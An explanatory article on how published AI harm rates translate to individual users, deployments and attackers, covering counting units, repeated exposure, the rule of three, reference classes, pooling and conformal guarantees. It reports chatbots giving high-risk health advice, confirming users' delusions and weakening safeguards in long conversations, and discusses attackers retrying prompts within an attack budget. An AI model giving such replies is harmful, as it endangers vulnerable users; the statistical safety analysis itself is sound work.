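# What population-level AI safety statistics imply for individual users, deployments and attackers

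## What a published harm rate says

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish statistics on how often those models behave badly. Some come from samples of real conversations, and others come from tests that a developer runs before release and reports in a system card, the document that sets out a new model's safety results. Both kinds of statistic are harm rates. A harm rate is the share of the messages, conversations, users or test prompts examined for which a human or automated grader judged the model's behaviour harmful or against the developer's policy.

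A harm rate describes a population, but the people who look one up usually care about a single case, such as one person, one company's product or one determined attacker. Applying the rate to that case requires further assumptions, starting with which population to count it in. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of making this choice the reference class problem.

### Units of counting

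The same model can have very different harm rates depending on whether the rate counts replies, conversations or some other unit. If a chatbot gives one harmful reply in a conversation of fifty replies, the harm rate is 2% by reply and 100% by conversation.

The same thing happens in real data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had another language model score the health advice, grading each conversation by its worst reply. By this measure, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country, and 52% to 62% of the users who had asked about health had at least one such conversation. The two figures are equally correct, since the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of users.

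A rate per user also needs a time period, since a user has more chances to get a bad reply in a year than in a week. Some published figures that look like harm rates are prevalences, which measure how common a situation is regardless of how the model responds. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users.

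A score of 99% can mean different things within one document, because different tests count different units. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the standard safety tests grade only the final reply of a conversation, while the simulated mental-health conversations are graded on every reply. A simulation of coding work counts tasks. In one set of jailbreak tests, where an attacker tries to get the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, the model passes only if it resists all n attempts. OpenAI also built many of these test sets from cases its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that error rates on them are not representative of average traffic.

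The share of all messages in which a model fails in a given situation is the prevalence of that situation multiplied by the harm rate within it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, make this calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, an early small model from Anthropic. It failed to refuse 2.2% of the self-harm prompts in one benchmark, and such prompts made up about 0.05% of the messages in a public collection of real chats. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.001%, or one message in 90,000. The estimate is crude, because benchmark prompts may not resemble what people in distress write. On these numbers, though, someone who sends such a message faces a risk about 2,000 times the average across all messages.

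### Violations and injuries

Graders almost always mark the model's text or actions, rather than what happened to anyone afterwards. The main measure in the Astra system card is whether the model's responses and actions break OpenAI's safety policies. A reply that breaks a policy can hurt nobody, because the user ignored it or was only testing. Replies can also do damage without breaking any rule that a grader would think to apply. Advice to fast, for example, is harmless to most healthy adults but dangerous to somebody with an ulcer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say explicitly that they observed risk scores, not health outcomes.

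Research can sometimes come a little closer to measuring actual harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They found that 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. They also looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048%. The second group isn't a subset of the first, because they also searched conversations with moderate potential for distortion. They consider the 0.048% figure a likely lower bound. Users who act on bad guidance and regret it have no particular reason to return and tell the chatbot.

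A fall in a harm rate doesn't necessarily mean a proportional fall in harm. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has checked the scale against outcomes. They found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly on a pass-or-fail proportion, which they recommend calling an observed frequency instead of a probability.

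### Three readers of the same number

Suppose a developer reports that 0.01% of its chatbot's replies are harmful, and three people read the report.

A vulnerable user might be a woman in an acute crisis who writes to the chatbot for hours every night. She needs to know the harm rate for people in a similar crisis, over as many messages as she sends.

Another reader runs a company that is about to put the model into its own product. This is a deployment, the model as actually used, with the company's system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any customer writes), tools, data and customers. The developer may have measured the rate on quite different traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. It excluded ChatGPT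 Enterprise and the API, the interface through which other companies build on the models, and notes that its estimates best represent the remaining traffic. A bank building on the API would therefore get a rate that doesn't include its kind of use.

The third reader is an attacker, who chooses the target, writes the request, reads any refusal and tries again. He may need only one success. Nearly all the messages used to calculate the 0.01% rate are ones he would never send.

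### A worked example

In a made-up example, 10,000 users each send a chatbot 100 messages in one month, so it gives 1,000,000 replies. Graders find 100 of the replies harmful. The harm rate is 100 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

Suppose first that the risk is the same for everyone, so each reply to each user has a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The chance that all 100 replies to a user are harmless is 0.9999^100, or about 99%, so the user has about a 1% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply.

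Now suppose that the whole risk falls on 100 users, perhaps because only people in a certain kind of crisis write the messages that lead to harmful replies. Those users receive 10,000 replies between them, including all 100 harmful ones, so their risk per reply is 1%. The chance that all 100 of a user's replies are harmless is 0.99^100, or about 0.366, so each of these users has about a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply.

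| | Risk even across all users | Risk on 100 users only |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate, by reply | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Risk per reply for a user at risk | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply in 100, for a user at risk | 1% | 63% |
| The same chance for the other 9,900 users | 1% | 0% |
| Expected number of users with at least one harmful reply | about 100 | about 63 |

As the last row shows, counting affected users instead of harmful replies makes the concentrated population look safer: 0.63% of users are affected rather than 1%. This is because some people receive more than one harmful reply, and about 26 can be expected to receive two or more. For readers to tell the populations apart, a developer has to publish the rate for the group at risk, or at least how the failures are distributed over users. Statisticians call such differences in risk heterogeneity.

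In the concentrated case, a company that runs a crisis line could have a harm rate of 1%, because all its users may be like the 100, while one that sells tax software could have a rate of zero. An attacker outside the 100 can put himself in their position by learning what they write.

### Repeated exposure

The calculation above is an instance of a general formula. If each reply has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n is

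1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reply independently has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 1% in 100 replies, 9.5% in 1,000 and 63% in 10,000. This chance is close to the harm rate multiplied by the number of replies while that product is small, then levels off towards 100%.

The formula holds only if p is the same for every reply and the replies are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Chatbot conversations break both conditions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. Failures probably also cluster, since each reply builds on the ones before it.

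If p varies between replies in a known way and the replies are independent, the chance of no failures is the product of each reply's chance of not failing. If the replies depend on each other in an unknown way, the chance of at least one failure can't be calculated exactly, but it is at least the largest of the separate chances and at most their sum. For 100 replies at 0.01% each, that is between 0.01% and 1%, so dependence can make the 1% estimate far too high but hardly too low. The serious mistake is to use the population's p for a vulnerable user instead of her own, which in the worked example gives 1% instead of 63%.

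The simple formula can greatly overestimate how many users are exposed to risk, as the health conversations show. The 754 users in that study who asked about health averaged about 21 such conversations each, and 22% of all the conversations were high-risk. With those averages, the formula implies that more than 99% of users had at least one high-risk conversation, but the actual share was between 52% and 62%. Some of the gap must come from people who asked only once or twice, and some may come from high-risk conversations being concentrated among particular users.

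For an attacker, n is the attack budget, the number of attempts allowed. At 1% per attempt, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But a 1% failure rate on a test could mean that one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case repeating a failed prompt is useless. It could also mean that every prompt works one time in a hundred, so repeating any of them enough times will probably work. Most tests can't distinguish between these cases because they sample only one or a few replies to each prompt, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out. In that study, repeated sampling drew harmful replies to many harmful requests from supposedly safe models, without any jailbreak.

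### When no failure has turned up

If a test finds no failures, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate is unlikely to be exactly zero. Medicine commonly handles this with the rule of three, which puts an upper limit on the true rate. After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 3/n.

The rule follows from the same formula. If the true rate is p, a clean run of n trials has probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this probability 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. They applied it to published series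 of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and calculated that the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

The Astra system card reports that OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work, and that its automated monitor flagged none of Astra's runs at the highest severity level. Three divided by 54,218 gives an upper bound of about one task in 18,000, provided the tasks are independent and representative. This bound applies only to flags, though, and a monitor can miss things. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, asks anyone who reports zero events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

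A harm-rate bound for a particular group also depends only on the tests that cover that group. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three separately to subgroups by age and sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A developer who finds no harm in 30,000 test conversations can bound the overall harm rate at one in 10,000. But if only 60 of those conversations simulate a teenager in crisis, the bound for such teenagers is 3/60, or 5%. If none involves an attacker who adapts to refusals, the test gives no bound for such attackers.

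### Estimates and guarantees

A measured harm rate is an estimate and can be wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that one kind of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would occur at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate measured after release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A confidence interval wouldn't necessarily have helped, since it accounts for random variation in the sample but not for differences between the test and real use.

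A guarantee is a bound proved under stated assumptions, and its value to a given reader depends on what it averages over. Let p(u, x) be the chance that the model replies harmfully when user u sends message x, and suppose a developer wants to keep harm below 0.02%.

An average (or marginal) guarantee bounds the mean of p(u, x) over all users and all their messages. Both populations in the worked example meet the 0.02% limit, including the one where a hundred people each have a 63% chance of a harmful reply. The rule of three gives such a bound with 95% confidence.

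A guarantee for each individual is a form of conditional guarantee. It requires the mean harm rate over each user's own messages to stay below 0.02%. The even population passes. The concentrated one fails because the hundred users at risk face a rate of 1%, fifty times the limit. The vulnerable user would want this guarantee, and it would cap her chance of a harmful reply at 2% over a hundred messages, whether or not the replies are independent.

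A worst-case guarantee uses no averages. It requires p(u, x) to stay below 0.02% for every user and every message, including messages that an attacker has designed to make the model fail. The concentrated population fails this test too, since users who average 1% per reply must be sending some messages above the limit. The even population stays within the limit on the messages its users sent, but those were ordinary messages, so they don't show how the model would respond to ones that an attacker had designed. Even with a limit of 0.02% on every attempt, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success over 15,000 independent attempts if each came close to the limit, so a worst-case guarantee against a persistent attacker has to state the attack budget it covers.

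## Theory: the choice of reference class

The worked example above put all the users at risk into one group with a single harm rate. Real users belong to many groups at once, each with its own rate. A reference class is the group whose observed frequency is used as the probability for one of its members. The statistics alone don't determine which of a user's groups to use.

Suppose a depressed 16-year-old is talking to a chatbot late at night, in Portuguese, in a conversation that has passed 100 messages. The developer has graded 100 million conversations and knows the harm rate for each of these traits separately, but not for the combination.

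| Conversations | Number | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.010% |
| In Portuguese | 5,000,000 | 750 | 0.015% |
| Late at night | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.020% |
| User under 18 | 10,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.030% |
| More than 100 messages | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.100% |
| User shows signs of depression | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.200% |

Her conversation belongs in every row, so one could put the risk at anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The risk could also fall outside that range. If only 500 of the 100 million conversations have all five traits, all or none of those 500 could be harmful without changing any figure in the table.

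### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (first published 1866). He imagined a man named John Smith who is English and has tuberculosis, and asked which group's death rate applies to him. If one group lies inside another, Venn preferred the narrower one, because its members resemble Smith in more ways. But a very narrow group has too few members to give a stable rate, so he would drop one trait after another until the group was large enough.

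Venn found no such answer for groups that merely overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and helps nine in ten consumptives. Both statistics can be true, yet they support opposite advice for a consumptive Englishman. A doctor would probably go by the state of the man's lungs rather than his birthplace, but would be relying on medical knowledge, not the two statistics. Venn thought such figures describe averages and justify no conclusion about Smith in particular.

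The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the preference for narrow groups its standard form in 1949. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* states the rule as choosing the narrowest class for which one can make a reliable frequency judgement, and finds its main elements in Venn's earlier work. The rule doesn't help with the 16-year-old, because the narrowest group must lie inside the others, and none of the five groups in the table lies inside another. The depression group is the smallest, but it isn't the narrowest in this sense. In such cases, Reichenbach advised waiting for data on the overlap between the groups before drawing a conclusion.

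Thorn describes two further difficulties. First, the narrowest class contains only the conversation in question, so its harm rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows in advance which. Second, a class can be rigged, for example by taking all the harmful conversations with depressed users and adding the girl's. This class is much narrower than the class of all conversations with depressed users, and its harm rate is almost 100%, but that rate is no evidence about her conversation. Most philosophers have excluded such classes by requiring "projectable" ones, roughly those that support generalisation, without explaining exactly which classes qualify.

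### Combining the rates of overlapping groups

Several philosophers have tried to answer where Reichenbach refused to, and another of Thorn's papers, *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, compares three attempts. The three methods give very different results even from only two of the girl's traits, depression (0.2%) and a long conversation (0.1%).

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would conclude only that the probability lies between the two known rates, 0.1% and 0.2%. But if two dangers make each other worse, the probability could be higher than 0.2%.

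Thorn's own solution combines the two rates, r₁ and r₂, in a formula:

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

In his example, 60% of residents in a building's south-facing flats own a car, and 40% of residents on its third floor do. Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor, and the formula gives him a 50% chance of owning a car. Applied to the two harm rates, the formula gives about 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, which is one-fiftieth of the rate for all conversations. The result is so low because 50% is the formula's neutral point, so any rate below 50% lowers the estimate, even one that is twenty times the average.

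John Pollock's formula also uses the overall rate, u:

r₁r₂(1 − u) / (u(1 − r₁ − r₂) + r₁r₂)

If u is the 0.01% rate for all conversations, the result is about 2%. This is the same as multiplying the odds by about 20 for depression and about 10 for length, or about 200 in total. Thorn objects that the formula gives peculiar answers when the overall rate is extreme. For example, if 1% of all things have some property, but half the members of each of two groups have it, the formula gives 99% for the overlap. For rare harms, though, leaving out the overall rate seems the worse mistake. Multiplying the odds for all five of the girl's traits gives about 15%, provided the traits raise the risk independently.

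For the two traits alone, the highest answer is about 10,000 times the lowest. Only data on depressed users in long conversations could show which answer is most accurate.

### Homogeneous classes

In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), the philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that a statistical explanation depends on which facts are relevant to an outcome rather than on whether they make it highly probable. He called a class homogeneous for an outcome if no further trait divides it into parts with different rates. He recommended using the broadest homogeneous class, whose definition leaves out irrelevant traits. In a review explaining the idea, Shalizi gives the example of birth control pills, which are irrelevant to whether a man gets pregnant.

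Under Salmon's proposal, a developer would stop dividing a reference class when further divisions made no difference to the failure rate. If the hour and the language don't affect that rate among depressed teenagers in long conversations, the developer can ignore both and have far more conversations to count.

J. Alberto Coffa, another philosopher, objected that no such classes exist, apart from trivial ones in which every member has the property or none does. He argued that some further fact can always divide a group whose members have different outcomes (Salmon, 1974, *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa*). Homogeneity is also hard to show in practice. To show that language makes no difference among depressed teenagers, a developer needs a good sample of them in each language, which is the data that was missing. Finding no difference in a small sample isn't evidence of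 homogeneity.

### Degrees of belief

Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argued that the problem remains even if a developer treats a probability as a personal degree of belief about one case rather than as a frequency. If a theory requires people to fit their beliefs to the evidence, they still have to choose which frequencies to fit. A theory that requires only that beliefs be consistent with each other avoids this choice, but gives people no reason to let the resulting numbers guide their decisions.

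Devanesan applies Hájek's argument to medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan replies that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

Hájek's partial solution was to treat every probability as conditional. The girl's risk given depression is 0.2% and her risk given Portuguese is 0.015%, and these don't contradict each other because they have different conditions. He conceded that this doesn't settle which probability someone should act on.

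### Individual risk

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) asks whether a person has an individual risk at all. His example is the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. A life insurer might use the death rate among people who share traits with Sam, such as age, sex and smoking habits. Dawid calls this an individualized risk and considers it useful. He doesn't accept it as Sam's individual risk, because a different choice of traits would give a different number, and because the insurer may have to ignore other things it knows about Sam.

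Dawid sees no clear reason to expect the rate to settle at a final value as the insurer adds more traits, and little evidence that it does. He calls this hypothetical final value the "deep" risk. The evidence would be hard to collect, because each new trait shrinks the matching group until only Sam is left.

Unlike Sam's next twelve months, a chatbot's next reply can be tested repeatedly under nearly identical conditions. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a developer can run the girl's exact conversation through the same model 10,000 times and count the harmful replies. But the resulting rate covers only replies to what she has already written. It doesn't measure what she is likely to write tomorrow, or how likely a harmful reply is to injure her.

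Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting with a probability forecast for each individual and checking the forecasts against what happens. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is right on average, but anyone who remembers yesterday's weather can do better. Dawid therefore requires forecasts to match the observed frequency on every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. He shows that any two sets of forecasts that meet this standard with the same information must agree in the long run.

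A valid risk therefore depends on the information used to estimate it. Two developers can correctly give the same user different risks if one knows only her age and the other also knows her mood. The agreement holds only in the limit, however, and does not determine any single person's risk. No forecasting method can guarantee in advance that its forecasts will meet the standard. Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist, but he would put limited confidence in a forecaster whose predictions had passed many such checks. He also thinks using only some of the known traits can be worthwhile, because the forecasts are then easier to validate.

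### The cost of narrowing

Every added trait divides the data further. By the rule of three, an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and each group needs its own 30,000. Fifty groups would need 1.5 million conversations, more than the 1.3 million behind Williams and colleagues' forecasts. Combining six age bands, four levels of distress, three conversation lengths, four times of day and 20 languages gives 5,760 groups, which would need about 173 million conversations.

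These figures are minimums, because they assume no failures occur. If a group's true rate is 1 in 20,000, well below the limit, 30,000 conversations have only a 22% chance of containing no failures. A single failure raises the number of conversations needed to about 47,000.

Testing many groups also makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. A group whose rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing, so if all 50 groups had that rate, two or three would probably pass. To be 95% confident in all 50 bounds at once, the developer needs about 69,000 clean conversations per group, or about 3.5 million in total.

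Ordinary sampling can't produce a useful bound for the girl's combination of traits. Even if all 500 such conversations were harmless, the upper bound would be 0.6%, or 60 times the target. Meeting the target would take 30,000 harmless conversations, and finding that many would mean searching about 6 billion. A developer could simulate the conversations instead, but would then have to show that the simulated teenagers write like real ones.

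### Pooling

The usual statistical compromise is partial pooling, which estimates a small group's rate partly from its own data and partly from the other groups. In a simple version, the estimate for a group with x failures in n conversations is

(x + m·p₀) / (n + m)

where p₀ is the average rate across groups, and m is the weight given to that average, expressed as a number of conversations. The analyst sets m by looking at how much the well-measured groups differ. The more alike they are, the larger m should be.

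Suppose p₀ is 0.01% and m is 10,000. A group with one failure in 500 conversations has an observed rate of 0.2%, but a pooled estimate of 2/10,500, or about 0.02%. The estimate for the million conversations with depressed users barely changes, because that group has so much data.

Pooling of this kind assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst knows nothing in advance that would distinguish one from another. In Dawid's example, an examiner who knows that students differ in ability, but not which ones are able, can reasonably use the overall failure rate for any of them. Once the examiner learns that one student is particularly bright, that rate is no longer right for that student.

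A developer already has reasons to expect more harm among depressed teenagers in very long conversations. If the true failure rate in these conversations is 1%, 500 of them will contain about five failures. Pooling them with 10,000 other conversations that contain one failure gives an estimate of 6/10,500, or 0.057%, which is about a seventeenth of the true rate for these teenagers.

The developer can reduce this error by pooling the data through a statistical model that includes the traits. In a typical model, each trait multiplies the odds of harm by a fixed factor, so all 2 million long conversations help to estimate the effect of length. The girl's estimate then moves towards those of similar high-risk users instead of the overall average. This requires another assumption, that length has the same proportional effect on a depressed teenager as on an adult fixing computer code. The earlier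 figure of 15% relies on a cruder version of this assumption, because its calculation also leaves out the tendency of some traits to occur together.

### Average effects in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when they apply the average result of a clinical trial to one patient. The GUSTO-I trial compared drugs that dissolve blood clots in people having heart attacks. Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren re-analysed data on 30,510 of its patients in *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect by risk modeling*. Mortality was 6.3% with tPA and 7.3% with streptokinase, so on average tPA saved one more life per 100 patients. One patient's benefit could be much larger or smaller than this, because some patients had a far higher risk of dying before treatment.

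*Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power of clinical trial subgroup analysis* shows how much this can matter. Suppose a treatment halves every patient's risk of a bad outcome. Among patients with a five-year risk of 40%, it prevents 20 bad outcomes per 100 patients, or one for every five treated. Among patients with a 4% risk, it prevents only two per 100, or one for every 50 treated. If the treatment also caused an equally serious injury in three of every 100 patients, it would benefit the first group on balance and harm the second.

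Dividing the patients by one trait at a time is a poor remedy. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* points out that such analyses rarely have enough patients, so they can miss real differences or exaggerate them. Patients also differ in several traits at once.

Many medical statisticians therefore combine the traits into one score that predicts each patient's risk without the treatment. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* recommends that trials report both relative and absolute benefit at different levels of predicted risk. It also recommends scores developed on other data over scores fitted to the trial itself, which can exaggerate the differences between patients. Steyerberg and colleagues built their model from six predictors of death within 30 days. Their approach assumes that the treatment has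 the same relative effect at every level of risk, which may not hold, particularly if the treatment does some harm.

An AI developer could use the same method by sorting conversations into five bands of predicted risk. Checking all five against a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take at least 150,000 conversations, instead of 1.5 million for 50 separate groups. The 16-year-old would get the rate for her band. That band might also contain many adults whose conversations have similar risk scores but go wrong much less often than hers.

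## Theory: which guarantees can hold for one person

Group rates, pooled rates and risk bands can all be wrong about the 16-year-old. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied how far a guarantee for the average user can be extended to someone like her.

### Coverage averaged over everyone

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into ranges, with a proof of how often the ranges contain the true value. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who tells a patient how far a drug will lower her blood pressure. Suppose a model predicts a fall of 12.5 mmHg, and the doctor has 99 past patients with known results. To get 90% coverage, the doctor sorts the model's errors on those patients by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 2.5 mmHg, the doctor tells the patient to expect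 a fall of 10 to 15 mmHg.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the others, the model's error for her is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true even of a poor model, which produces wider ranges. A developer could apply the same method to a filter that labels a chatbot's replies. The filter would output "harmful", "harmless" or, in uncertain cases, both, and its output would include the correct label at least 90% of the time.

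That 90% is an average over everyone. If coverage is 95% for nine-tenths of people and 45% for the rest, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor whose statements are right 95% of the time could be wrong about every patient under 25, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total.

An average failure rate limits how many people can have a high failure rate. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that if the average failure rate is at most α, then at least a share 1 − δ of people have a failure rate of at most α/δ. If average coverage is 90%, meaning a 10% failure rate, at least 80% of people must have coverage of 50% or more. When δ is 10%, α/δ is 100%, so the bound guarantees no coverage for the worst-off tenth.

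The proof uses Markov's inequality, which also applies to harm rates. If the average harm rate is 0.01%, at most 1% of equally active users can face a rate of 1% or more. The concentrated population in the worked example reaches this limit, with 100 of its 10,000 users at 1%.

Colombo also derives a tighter bound from the variance in harm rates between people. If a developer could show that users' harm rates had a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, at most about one user in 10,000 could face a rate of 1% or more. Because nobody observes a user's rate directly, Colombo estimates the variance from similar cases, and the bound holds only if those estimates are accurate to within a known margin.

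### The impossibility of individual coverage

A patient would prefer 90% coverage for people exactly like her. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every individual from a finite sample without assumptions about the population. For numerical predictions, a method with this guarantee must usually give infinitely long ranges. For labels, it must include each possible label at least 90% of the time, so a filter would answer "harmful or harmless" for at least 80% of replies.

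The proofs compare two populations that are almost impossible to tell apart from the data. Suppose a certain kind of user accounts for one conversation in 100 million, and a developer grades 30,000 conversations. There is a 99.97% chance that the sample includes no conversations with these users. Now imagine two worlds that are identical except that the chatbot is always harmless to these users in one and always harmful to them in the other. The developer will almost certainly see the same data in both worlds, so any method will give the same answer in both. A method that is right in the harmful world has to allow for harm to these users, so it can't rule out harm in the safe world either.

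Assuming that similar people face similar risks would exclude the harmful world. Lei and Wasserman use an assumption of this kind to show that their ranges approach correct individual coverage as the sample grows. The assumption is risky for language models because a small change in wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

The theorems do not cover profiles common enough to recur, because a method can then rely on exact matches alone. Chat transcripts technically fall under this exception, since the number of texts of a given length is finite. But the two-worlds argument still applies to any transcript too rare to appear in the sample, which in practice means nearly all long ones.

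Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without naming the groups. One crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the failures then fall on one-tenth of people, that tenth still has 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that, when no exact profile recurs, no method can achieve the guarantee with essentially narrower ranges. If the profiles are detailed enough, "every group" includes groups made up largely of people for whom the method fails, much like the rigged reference classes that Thorn describes.

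The same arithmetic makes it hard to guarantee a low harm rate for every group. Suppose a developer wants a harm rate below 0.02% in every group that receives at least 1% of replies. The overall rate would have to be below 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 1.5 million replies without a failure. Protecting groups that receive one reply in a million would take about 15 billion.

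### Groups named in advance

Useful guarantees become possible again if the developer specifies the groups beforehand. Lei and Wasserman explain that a group with a positive share of the population provides repeated observations, unlike a unique individual.

The simplest method ranks the errors separately within each group. Vovk tested it on a standard collection of 4,601 emails, aiming for an error rate of 5%. The table gives the average error rates over eight random splits of the data.

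| | All messages | Legitimate email | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking for all messages | 5.75% | 3.64% | 9.06% |
| Separate rankings for email and spam | 5.11% | 5.10% | 5.15% |

With a single ranking, the filter made almost twice as many errors on spam as its nominal rate implied. A filter for harmful replies could have the same fault, since harmful replies are also a minority with their own error rate. A separate ranking for each group fixes this, but the groups can't overlap and each needs enough cases. Vovk suggests keeping a typical group above about 100 cases.

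*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) allows the groups to overlap. Its method adds some randomness to the ranges and achieves exactly 90% coverage in every listed group, without assumptions about the population. Without the randomness, coverage is still at least 90% but may be higher than necessary. For example, with 50 groups and 100,000 cases, a group with 1% of the population would get between 90% and 95%.

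The girl could then have 90% coverage as a teenager, as a Portuguese speaker and as a depressed user. As with the harm rates for her separate traits, this wouldn't guarantee 90% coverage for users with all three traits unless the developer listed that group too.

The 90% is also an average over the samples that the developer might have drawn. In practice a developer calibrates once and may draw an unlucky sample. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound for the sample actually drawn. The shortfall it allows is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population, so it is ten times as large for a group of 1% as for a group of 10%.

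The method of Gibbs and colleagues can also help a company with its own deployment, because it can cover changes in the mix of users. Suppose a bank's customers are older than the developer's users, but people of the same age get the same results. The guarantee carries over to the bank if the developer accounted for the age difference when calibrating. It no longer holds if the bank writes a new system prompt, since the model may then reply differently to the same person.

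A developer can also define groups by a rule, such as one group for each possible patient, made up of everyone similar to that patient. Barber and colleagues show that this can work when similarity depends on few traits and the sample is large, but fails when there are more than twice as many traits as cases. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups that depend partly on the outcome, which would allow a group such as harmful replies to teenagers. One of its tests was detecting toxic comments.

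### Multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it assigns a 2% probability happen about 2% of the time. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a predictor multicalibrated if this also holds, to within a small error, inside every group on a list. If the list includes depressed users and teenagers, about 2% of each group's conversations with a predicted risk of 2% should turn out harmful. Dawid's standard for forecasts is similar, but it isn't limited to groups on a list.

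To build such a predictor, a developer starts with an existing one and searches for a group and a predicted value at which it is wrong. The developer moves those predictions to the observed frequency, then searches again. Each correction makes the predictor more accurate overall, so the process eventually ends.

The method needs graded outcomes, a rule that assigns people to groups using the available data, and a minimum group size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a bound on the number of cases needed, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Group size matters much more, since lowering the minimum from 10% of the population to 0.1% multiplies the bound by 1,000. They rule out protecting every possible subgroup, because that would require nearly perfect predictions, which a small sample can't support.

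According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), halving the permitted error takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. This difference disappears if the list of groups is short and fixed.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, used the technique to predict whether a small language model's answers were correct. They first calibrated the predictor within each topic. For computer-security answers with a predicted chance of 70% to 80%, the average prediction was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% that were correct. But when the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Calibrating by topic had left these errors in place because it didn't group answers by their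 reasoning. Adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the predictor's squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks.

Multicalibration also doesn't make a chatbot safer. A multicalibrated predictor could correctly estimate a 5% risk for a group of depressed teenagers. To lower that risk, the developer would have to act on the predictions, for example by withholding replies with a high predicted risk.

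### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a guarantee for every person, whatever the population looks like. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for organisations that publish statistics from confidential records. The organisation adds random noise to its results so that they reveal little about whether any particular person is in the data.

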